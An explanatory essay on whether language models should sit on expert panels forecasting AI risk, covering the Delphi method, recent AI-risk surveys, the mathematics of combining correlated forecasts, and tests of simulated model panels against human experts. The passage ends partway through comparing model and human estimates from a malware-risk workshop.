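# Should language models sit on expert panels forecasting AI risk?

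## Expert panels on AI risk and the places a language model could take

An expert panel on AI risk is a group of specialists who estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to cause particular harms, and how bad those harms would be. People ask experts because there is little other evidence. An insurer can use last year's house fires to price fire cover, but no AI system has yet helped to kill a million people, and the systems that might do it in 2030 do not exist yet. Some harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, do leave a record, but the technology changes so fast that last year's total is a weak guide to the total five years from now.

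Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, write that statistical models are usually more accurate than human judgement when both have the same data, so forecasters should turn to experts only where data are missing or the future will not resemble the past. AI risk fits that description well. They also warn that expertise seems to help more in judging current conditions than in predicting how they will change, which is easy to forget when a panel gives a precise percentage.

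Expert elicitation is any structured procedure for getting probabilities or estimates from experts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now cheap enough, and good enough at some kinds of forecasting, that adding them to expert panels is a serious proposal. Whether they should be added depends on whether their answers contain information that the human experts lack.

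### The Delphi method

The best-known kind of expert elicitation is the Delphi method, a survey in rounds. Each expert answers anonymously, sees a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties, devised it in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the method aims for the most reliable consensus a group of experts can reach, using a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback" in between.

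According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts (four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer) estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, so the highest was a hundred times the lowest. After further rounds, the answers ranged from 167 to 360, and the highest was about twice the lowest. Nobody has been able to check whether the correct number lies within that range.

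A Delphi study today goes roughly like this:

1. The organisers, or facilitators, recruit people whose knowledge covers the subject between them. Rowe and Wright suggest 5 to 20 experts from different specialities. Experiments with panels of between three and 11 people found no clear effect of size.
2. Each panellist answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. In the classical version this round is open-ended and the panellists themselves list the issues that matter, but most modern studies skip that and start with fixed questions.
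3. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, ideally with the reasons. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described, anyone outside the middle half had to defend the answer or think again.
4. Panellists revise, or decline to. The rounds continue until the answers stop moving, which generally takes two or three.
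5. The facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers, with equal weight for every panellist.

Anonymity is meant to stop panelists from deferring to the most senior or most talkative member, and to let them change their minds without losing face.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments comparing Delphi with other methods. Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of estimates from people who did not interact, or from the panel's own first round, in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and equally accurate in two. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

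The 12 wins for Delphi are weaker evidence than the count suggests. According to Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter, five studies found significant gains over the rounds, though two of those may have reported the same data. In five more, Delphi came out ahead more often than not, or by a margin short of statistical significance. In the remaining two it helped only under some conditions, such as when panellists knew the subject. The experimenters mostly used students, asked them questions like the diameter of Jupiter, and gave them only an average as feedback, without reasons. Rowe and Wright consider this a poor test of what Delphi can do. Sackman (1974) had already been harsher in *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND. He called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires instead.

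One of the ties was a 1990 experiment by J. A. Sniezek in which all the panellists held the same information. Rowe and Wright remark that Delphi then had no basis for an improvement, since feedback moves knowledge from people who have it to people who don't. The content of the feedback also matters. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists only the others' reasons and some only the others' averages. Panellists who saw averages changed their forecasts more but improved them less. Those who saw reasons tended to move towards the right answer when they did change.

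The leading explanation of why rounds help is that the panellists who know least revise their answers most. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reported that the size of a panellist's revision in RAND's experiments depended on how far their answer was from the group's median and from the true answer. Rowe and Wright later found that the panellists who were most accurate in the first round changed their answers least, so the average moved towards them. This mechanism requires that panellists know different amounts and that the well-informed ones mostly keep their answers.

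### 272 experts on 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi on AI risk between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 people in 37 countries through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people the team approached by invitation or referral, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

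The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 documented risks into groups ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe, catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert could therefore record that the harm would probably be modest but had a 15% chance of being catastrophic, which a single rating would hide. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

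"Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or equivalent harm, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state, on one of eight other scales.

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that can deceive, hack, design weapons or copy themselves. The average was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

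Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into an overall chance of catastrophe. They never asked for a joint probability, and the risks overlap and probably rise and fall together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The threshold is also lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because a $100 billion loss counts as much as a million deaths. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when pilot testers pointed out that some risks already cost more than that every year. They say small changes to such thresholds could push individual risks across the 10% line.

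The panellists were specialists with no record as forecasters. Some had volunteered, and all were rating the dangers of a field they had chosen to work in. The 10% is probably best read as a measure of how worried specialists are about their own field. The panellists disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level, and the number of raters behind each average ranged from 34 to 163.

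### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A Delphi study records expert opinion at one point in time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track how opinion changes. The panel began in June 2025, and the institute plans to put new questions to the same people about once a month until 2028. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

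Panellists give probabilities or estimates and explain them in writing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had 1.7 million words of explanation to analyse after the first three waves. They attribute roughly half of the variation in the forecasts to the uncertainty that each expert expresses and half to disagreement between experts. The institute tries to write questions that events will settle, so that it can eventually check who was right. It has already had to correct its reporting of one question whose wording readers disputed.

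The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives a chance of roughly 15% that one happens by 2031.

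By comparison, the Delphi panel gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths rather than LEAP's 50. The comparison is rough because the LEAP figure multiplies medians, while the Delphi figures are means, which a few very alarmed panellists can pull up. The Delphi definition also included harms to democracy and privacy. Still, two well-qualified panels answering within a year of each other do not obviously agree, so there is no single "expert view" against which to judge a language model's forecasts.

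### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts can be scored once events settle the question. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023), the usual measure is a "proper" scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

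Suppose two panellists each forecast ten unlikely events, and one of the ten happens. The first panellist said 10% every time. Nine of those forecasts score 0.1² = 0.01 and one scores 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.09. The second said 2% every time and averages about 0.096. The first was better calibrated and has a slightly better (lower) score. Had none of the ten events happened, the second would have done better, with 0.0004 against 0.01. The two disagreed by a factor of five about the risk, and a single event decides which of them has the better score. People who disagree about AI catastrophe often hold estimates like these, so even in 2031 the scores will be little help in judging who had the risk right. Evidence on the accuracy of language models has to come mostly from more ordinary questions.

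### Where a model could sit

The most direct option is a mixed panel, in which the model is a panellist and its answer counts towards the result. One argument for this is accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus outscored a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. A model could also help where experts are scarce, as on the Delphi panel, which had only 34 raters on environmental harm. But if all answers count equally, one model among 34 experts has a thirty-fifth of the total weight, and 34 copies of it would have half. Copies cost almost nothing, so the organisers would be deciding how many seats one model gets.

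A more cautious arrangement reports the model's forecast separately. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets the forecasts of three AI systems next to those of experts and of the Metaculus community. Readers can compare them, and the AI forecasts don't change the experts' figure. But this arrangement gives up any accuracy that might come from combining the AI and expert forecasts.

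Organisers could also run a simulated panel, which consists only of language-model instances, usually each given a different written role, or persona, such as malware analyst or economist. Simulated panels appeal because they are fast and cheap, and even more because they can be repeated. Saeri and colleagues needed three months of surveys, and 58 of their 272 experts dropped out. A simulated panel could work through all 24 risks in an afternoon, then do it again with the financial threshold at $10 billion to see how much the answers depend on it. Human panellists would remember their first answers and eventually stop responding. Rowe and Wright complained that hardly anyone had varied one feature of a Delphi at a time, and simulated panels would make such experiments easy. The results would carry over to human panels only if models answer as people do, which researchers have begun to test.

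The last possibility is to use the model as an assistant between rounds. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that within a few years each expert would have a console linked to a computer that calculated the group's response and sent it back. Language models can now summarize the experts' reasons too, and the Delphi on AI risk has already used AI this way. In its third round, the screen on AI systems with goals of their own showed an "AI-Generated Summary of Expert Comments" above the 12 original comments. This role is more influential than it looks. Panellists in a Delphi never meet, so whoever writes the summary controls most of what they learn from one another. The AI-generated summary began with the worried experts and covered the sceptics near the end. The study had no comparison group that saw only the comments, so nobody can tell whether the order changed anyone's estimates.

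In all of these roles, the model's answer may be an echo, meaning that it repeats opinions already in circulation. Its training data probably include earlier expert surveys, public forecasts and quite possibly the panellists' own papers. If it answers 10% because that is the number people quote, the panel is like Sniezek's, where everyone held the same information, except that it looks larger and more unanimous. A panel needs an independent signal, which is information that improves the combined answer and that the other answers do not already contain.

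Another worry is that a language model's answers may depend on how a question is worded. People's answers do too. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of respondents said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% did when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. However, people misread questions in different ways, and some of them complain. Several of the Delphi experts wrote that the item on the welfare of AI systems did not fit the harm scale, and the team left that risk out of its main figures. Copies of one model may all read a question the same way and give a number without objecting.

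The remaining worry is that language models could make a panel's forecasts less diverse. Delphi already narrows the spread of panellists' answers with each round, as Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction*. On AI risk, that spread is important information, since about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from experts disagreeing with each other. Personas that run on the same model may give similar answers despite their different job titles, so a panel that filled its empty seats with them could report a narrower range of opinion than the field holds.

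## When one more panellist improves a forecast

A narrower range of answers harms a panel if the combined forecast becomes less accurate, or if readers treat the agreement as evidence. The arithmetic of averages shows when each happens and gives an exact test of whether a new panellist adds an independent signal.

### Average error minus spread

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 20, and three panellists answer 10, 20 and 60. Their average is 30, so the panel's squared error is 10², or 100. The panellists' individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 1,600, which average about 567. Their spread, the average squared distance between each answer and the panel's average, is (400 + 100 + 900) ÷ 3, or about 467. The panel's squared error of 100 equals the average individual squared error, 567, minus the spread, 467.

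This works for any answers and any true value:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, write out the identity for yes/no questions, where the true value is 0 or 1, and credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 work on neural networks. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Since the spread is never negative, the average forecast always scores at least as well as the panellists do on average, and the gap grows as they disagree more.

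If a fourth panellist echoes the group and answers 30, the average stays at 30 and the squared error stays at 100, but the spread falls from 467 to 350. The panel appears to agree more but is no more accurate. Readers of its report would see only the narrower range, because nobody can calculate the average error without the true value. Similarly, the rounds of a Delphi make the panel more accurate only if the average error falls by more than the spread does, and organisers usually see only the spread.

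The identity does not prove that more varied panels forecast better. If the third panellist had said 100 instead of 60, the spread would have risen from 467 to 1,622, but the panel's squared error would also have risen, from 100 to 544. As *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out, the more diverse of two groups is sure to have the better average only when both have the same average squared error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of the literature on diverse groups, objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the identity. The spread can never exceed the average squared error, so a panel whose members are all nearly right has almost no spread and doesn't need any. The identity describes a panel that has already answered, so to decide whom to add, organisers need to know how the newcomer's errors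 relate to the panel's.

### The test for a newcomer

Suppose a panel and a possible new member have both answered many questions whose outcomes are now known. Let V be the panel's mean squared error, S the newcomer's, and c the average, over all the questions, of the panel's error times the newcomer's. This average is large and positive when the two tend to miss in the same direction.

If the newcomer gets a weight of w and the panel keeps 1 − w, the combined forecast has a mean squared error of

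(1 − w)²V + 2w(1 − w)c + w²S

With w at zero this is just V. For a very small w, the terms in w² hardly matter and the whole expression is roughly V − 2w(V − c). A small weight therefore helps exactly when c is less than V. If r is the correlation between the two sets of errors, then c = r × √V × √S, and the condition becomes

r < √V ÷ √S

A forecaster's typical error is the square root of its mean squared error. The correlation between the newcomer's errors and the panel's has to be lower than the panel's typical error divided by the newcomer's. That limit is 1 for a newcomer as accurate as the panel and 0.5 for one whose typical error is twice as large.

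The r in this condition differs slightly from the textbook correlation coefficient, which is calculated after subtracting each forecaster's average error. Two forecasters who both overstate every risk by 5 points, and otherwise err at random, have a textbook correlation of zero but a c of 25, because c includes their shared bias.

The best weight is the one that makes the expression above as small as possible:

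w = (V − c) ÷ (V + S − 2c)

Adding a panellist's forecast, at the weight that minimises the combined error, reduces the panel's mean squared error by (V − c)² ÷ (V + S − 2c), where V is the panel's mean squared error, S is the new panellist's, and c is the average product of their errors. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives the same result for a language model joining an existing forecast, building on a method for combining forecasts that Bates and Granger published in 1969.

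Suppose a panel of 20 people has an average forecast with a typical error of 10 points, so V is 100. The table shows how four different newcomers would affect the panel. In the last column, the newcomer has one ordinary seat among 21, as in a Delphi.

| Newcomer's typical error | Correlation with the panel's errors | Best weight | Mean squared error at the best weight | Mean squared error with one seat in 21 |
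|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2 | 26% | 81.5 | 93.9 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 14% | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| 15 | 0.8 | −24% | 95.3 | 102.1 |
| 9.8 | 0.95 | 70% | 95.2 | 99.4 |

The newcomer in the top row is much less accurate than the panel but improves its forecast more than any other newcomer does, because it makes different mistakes. The newcomer in the bottom row is slightly more accurate than the panel but adds almost nothing from a single seat. A negative weight means that the panel should move its forecast away from the newcomer's. This is mathematically sound, but few organisers would dare to do it, and they would first need very good estimates of all three numbers.

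Real forecasts show the same pattern. Tiwari and colleagues combined four language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet adding the models improved those forecasts by 3.35%. The models were fairly weak and had no access to search, so the size of the gain may not carry over to today's best systems. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but leaving it out of the combination reduced accuracy far more than leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts closely resembled each other. They had only 113 questions and trust the ranking more than the exact margins.

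Tiwari and colleagues found that the possible gain from combining a model's forecast with an existing one fell by about half when the model saw the existing forecast before answering. Delphi panels show every panellist the group's answers between rounds, so a model that revises in the usual way could lose much of its value to the panel, and its first-round answer may be more useful.

The condition also gets easier to meet as the panel gets worse, since a larger V raises the limit on r. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds this in simulations, where an AI with a correlation of 0.75 adds little to a precise human forecast and more to a noisy one. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are presumably very noisy, which is a reason to try a model there, provided the model's own errors don't grow just as fast.

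### Ten copies of one model

Suppose ten human experts each make errors that average zero and have a variance of 1, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, give the variance of the average of k such people as

(1 ÷ k) × [1 + (k − 1) × 0.3]

For ten people this comes to 0.37. If their errors were independent it would be 0.1.

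Adding one language model that is as accurate as a human expert, and as correlated with the humans as they are with each other, lowers the variance from 0.37 to 0.364, an improvement of less than 2%. If the organisers then add nine more copies that all give the same answer, the model has half the total weight. The variance becomes a quarter of 0.37, plus a quarter of 1, plus half of 0.3, or about 0.49. That is a third higher than the variance for the ten humans alone, even though the panel has twice as many members.

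The formula for the best weight shows why. With V at 0.37, S at 1 and c at 0.3, the best weight is 0.07 ÷ 0.77, which is exactly one eleventh, or one seat on a panel of eleven. Two copies of the model leave the panel barely better than it was without the model, at 0.368 compared with 0.37, and three make it worse, at 0.379.

Equal weighting is generally a reasonable rule. Clemen (1989) concluded in *Combining forecasts*, a review of the research, that simple ways of combining forecasts often work about as well as complicated ones. Diebold and colleagues show that a simple average is the best possible combination when all forecasters are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. A panel of ten humans and ten copies of one model is far from meeting the equal-correlation condition.

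Giving the copies different personas is meant to fix this. If the errors of ten personas had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the variance of the mixed panel would be 0.47, hardly better than with identical copies. If the personas differed as much as the humans do, it would be 0.335. Counting the 20 seats as 20 experts assumes that they do.

Giving a model extra weight can still be right. If the model's variance were 0.5 instead of 1, with the same correlation of 0.3, its best weight would be about 35%, the equivalent of five or six seats, and the panel's variance would fall to about 0.31. The reason for the extra weight would be the model's accuracy, so one copy could carry it as well as six.

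Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. Page writes the expected squared error of an average as the squared bias, plus the variance divided by n, plus the covariance multiplied by (n − 1) ÷ n, where n is the number of panellists. As the panel grows, the variance term shrinks and the covariance term levels off, but the bias term stays the same. If everyone on a panel overstates the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the average does too, whether the panel has ten members or 272. A model that learned about the subject from their papers would probably overstate it as well. A model with the opposite bias could help a great deal, but nobody could tell which way it was biased without knowing the truth.

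### Experts who share their sources

Human experts are hardly independent of each other either, and statisticians worked out the consequences long before language models existed. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, often a surprisingly small number. When every pair of J experts has the same error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent experts is

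J ÷ [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Ten experts with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones, and adding more experts with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this formula to nine language models that judged the relationship between pairs of sentences, and estimated that they were worth a little over two independent judges.

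Economists' forecast errors are more strongly correlated than the 0.3 in the example. Diebold and colleagues studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023 and found average correlations between forecasters' errors of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging 15 forecasts for the next quarter leaves 82% of a single forecaster's mean squared error for growth and 61% for inflation. Averaging five to ten forecasts gives most of the improvement.

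To be worth adding to a panel, a language model has to improve the forecast more than the next available human would, but its errors don't have to be independent of the other panellists' errors. If ten economists each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their average forecast has an error variance of 0.82. An eleventh economist would reduce that to 0.818. An equally accurate model whose errors had a correlation of only 0.6 with the economists' would reduce it to 0.785. Even a partly independent forecaster is therefore valuable on a panel whose members all read the same reports, though a model trained on those reports may not be one.

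Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, trace the correlation mostly to the information itself. In their model, each expert forms an opinion by weighing up the available clues and adding some random error. Experts end up agreeing when they weigh the clues alike, but above all when the clues point the same way. They cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. (That is agreement between answers, which is not quite the same as shared error, since people who are all right also agree.)

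They also describe the extreme case, in which judges share one opinion and differ only by random noise. More judges then add no information beyond that opinion. Asking the same model the same question 50 times comes close to this. Averaging the 50 answers is worth doing because it removes the noise, but it leaves the opinion unchanged. Varying the prompt may not help much more. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compares averaging several people's judgements with averaging one person's judgements made using different methods. Both helped, but adding people generally helped much more.

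Broomell and Budescu summarise Hogarth's 1978 analysis as showing that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation within a group helps more than adding the one with the best individual record. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* adds that the best choice depends on the size of the group. It sorts forecasters into types whose members are equally accurate and tend to err together. The most accurate type should have the majority in a small group, and the type whose members' errors are least alike should have it in a large one. If instances of one model form a type, an accurate model could reasonably make up most of a panel of three. On a panel of 100, people should have most of the weight, as long as their errors are less alike than the model's.

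### Do varied Delphi panels do better?

In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues found that people who give advice on Delphi studies all seem to recommend varied panels, but there is little agreement about size. One source suggests 5 to 10 people for a varied panel, and another suggests 15 to 30 for a uniform one. Actual panels range from fewer than ten people to several thousand.

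Direct evidence that variety makes Delphi panels more accurate is harder to find. Rowe and Wright mostly argue from the general case for combining judgements, and the experiments they cite are about panellists' knowledge. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, a panel of computing staff and a panel of naval personnel each became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions. This suggests a limit to how much variety helps, because a panellist who knows nothing about the subject widens the spread of answers without adding information.

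Belton and colleagues varied the diversity of opinion in an experiment with 252 people recruited online. Each participant answered ten yes/no forecasting questions, then read between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons and could revise their own. In the low-diversity version, everyone on the same side gave the same argument in different words, which is roughly what a panel of model copies would provide. In the high-diversity version, each side had three different arguments. The researchers measured workload, time and satisfaction, but did not test whether the forecasts improved. They found no sign that participants were overloaded in groups of up to 19, though those in groups of 19 found the varied arguments more work.

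The best data come from expert panels on questions whose answers researchers could check. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Adding experts improved a panel's statistical accuracy, meaning how well its stated uncertainty matched reality, but worsened its average percentage error. Dependence between the experts' central estimates worsened statistical accuracy but improved percentage error. These results are messier than the theory above, partly because the theory is about squared error, which is a different measure. They suggest that organisers should decide what they want a panel to be good at before they decide how varied to make it.

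Panels can also lose variety as experts drop out. Belton and colleagues cite research showing that when many people leave a Delphi, dissenters are more likely to be among them. The AI-risk Delphi lost about a fifth of its experts. Replacing them with a model that agrees with the people who stayed would make that problem worse.

### Questions that never resolve

V, S and c all depend on outcomes. Organisers can calculate them after a few months for most ordinary forecasting questions, but mostly can't for AI catastrophe.

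The bottom of the fraction for the best weight, V + S − 2c, is the average squared difference between the panel's answers and the newcomer's, so it can be calculated before the outcomes are known. If the experts keep saying 20% and the model keeps saying 5%, it is 0.0225 whatever happens. The top, V − c, depends on which of them is closer to the truth, and it determines whether the model should get most of the weight, none, or a negative weight. The model's disagreement with the experts could therefore reflect a strong independent signal or plain error.

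At most one of the AI-risk Delphi's two scenarios will come about, so nobody will ever be able to score the forecasts for the other. Few questions will resolve even for a scenario that does come about. The Delphi covered 24 risks, which gives at most 24 outcomes for each level of harm in 2030, and the risks overlap so much that the number of separate tests is lower. By comparison, the system Tiwari and colleagues built ignores the language models until it has 150 resolved questions to learn from.

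The usual workaround is to estimate V, S and c on questions that do resolve and assume that the relationship carries over. This is easy for a model, provided that the questions resolved after its training cutoff. It is harder for the humans, because the Delphi experts have no forecasting record and someone would first have to persuade them to answer a couple of hundred questions on topics such as elections and interest rates.

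Even then, the assumption is weakest on questions about AI risk, where it matters most. An expert and a model forecasting an interest-rate decision may have seen different news and can err in different ways. There is little news bearing on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and both have probably read the same few surveys and essays. Their errors are likely to be more alike on that question than on the questions used to measure those errors, so a weight for the model that looks right on ordinary questions would probably be too high.

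## Simulated panels compared with human panels

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI catastrophe in time to be useful, so researchers have tested language models on such questions indirectly. Usually they give a simulated panel the same questions that human experts answered in an earlier study, then compare the two sets of answers.

Much of the interest in simulated panels comes from people who build risk models, which break a harm into steps and need an estimate for each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For one of them, a ransomware scenario, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, with a range and a reason for every estimate. Covering all nine scenarios required thousands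 of estimates, for which the researchers used simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 specialists, also discusses using simulated experts to replace or supplement human ones.

### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), two computer scientists at a German cybersecurity research centre, ran the most thorough test so far in *Scalable Delphi*. Their panel consists of five personas that run on the same base model. For cybersecurity questions, the personas are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

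The panel completes two Delphi rounds, with another instance of the model as mediator. Each panellist gives an estimate, a range of plausible values and a written reason, and the mediator summarises the main arguments for higher and lower values without recommending a number. The panel's estimate is the mean of the final answers, or the median where a few very large answers would distort the mean. No human takes part once the question and the evidence are ready.

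A three-round Delphi with people typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz re-ran one human workshop with GPT-5.1 in five minutes for $1.69.

Nobody can check most of the estimates a risk model needs, so one proposal is to use two tests that any reliable forecaster should pass. Its estimates must be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and they must change sensibly when the evidence changes. A forecaster that fails either test is rejected. Agreement with human experts counts only as supporting evidence, because the experts may be wrong.

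### Questions with known answers

For the first test, Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks, which are collections of computer security tasks. Other researchers had already scored AI agents (language models that use software tools) on these tasks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's score, showed the panel the others, and asked for the missing one. This needed only one round, and they averaged the five answers.

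The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two frontier models in the study. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the true scores.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error from guessing the mean of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
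| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

Two models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. A third, Llama-4 Maverick, did noticeably worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74.

The BountyBench correlations overstate the panels' forecasting skill. The benchmark has three kinds of task, and agents found at most 12.5% of the vulnerabilities but repaired 25% to 90% of them. Anyone who knows that repairing is easier than finding can get a high correlation without knowing anything about the agents. Guessing the average for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Among scores for the same kind of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

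Lorenz and Fritz then hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks and left only the numbers. The correlation for scores of the same kind fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. A panellist who guesses near the middle of the visible scores will get a negative correlation, because the average of those scores is slightly lower when the agent being predicted is strong and slightly higher when it is weak. The negative figures therefore do not mean that the panellists mistook strong agents for weak ones. Restoring the benchmark descriptions alone barely helped, but restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy.

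So the panels relied on what they knew about particular AI systems, and they may simply have memorised the scores. Lorenz and Fritz checked this in two ways. First, they asked each model for the Cybench scores without showing it any of the other scores. The errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, roughly three to four times as large as before. Second, they looked separately at agents whose scores came out after each model's training cutoff. The errors there were only a little larger, at 5.3 and 6.7 points, and chance could explain the difference. BountyBench and CyberGym both appeared after the two models' training cutoffs.

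Memorised scores therefore explain little of the result. In one of the written reasons, the panellist ranks GPT-4o below Claude 4.5 Sonnet and above o3-mini, then picks a number between their scores. This is modest reasoning, because the panellist needs only a fair idea of which systems are stronger and the list supplies the numbers. Questions about AI catastrophe come with no list of similar cases with known answers.

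The set-up may also leak information about the scores, because some of the automatically written agent descriptions hint at them. The one for Claude 4 Opus on Cybench mentions its "higher success rate". The design seems to require the panel to read that description while estimating Claude 4 Opus's own score, which would make the estimate easier.

The panellists were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz say that readers should not treat the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. On CyberGym, the estimates were furthest off for agents that outperformed every agent on the list. Forecasting AI risk in 2030 requires the same kind of extrapolation, to systems more capable than any that exist now.

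### The malware workshop

Lorenz and Fritz next put three sets of questions from human studies to their panels. One set came from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, the organisation behind the ransomware study. In a two-hour online workshop, the researchers asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware with an AI model's help. They gave the experts a starting figure of 25% for a group without AI. For each of five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, they then asked for an estimate assuming that task was the hardest the AI could solve. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the AI models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve everything in the benchmark.

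The workshop had two very small groups, which Lorenz and Fritz treat as two human panels. Of 20 experts invited, nine took part and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread a question.

Averaged over the five tasks, the two human panels were 16.6 percentage points apart. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from the higher panel, much closer than the other human panel was. Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the higher panel, mostly above it.

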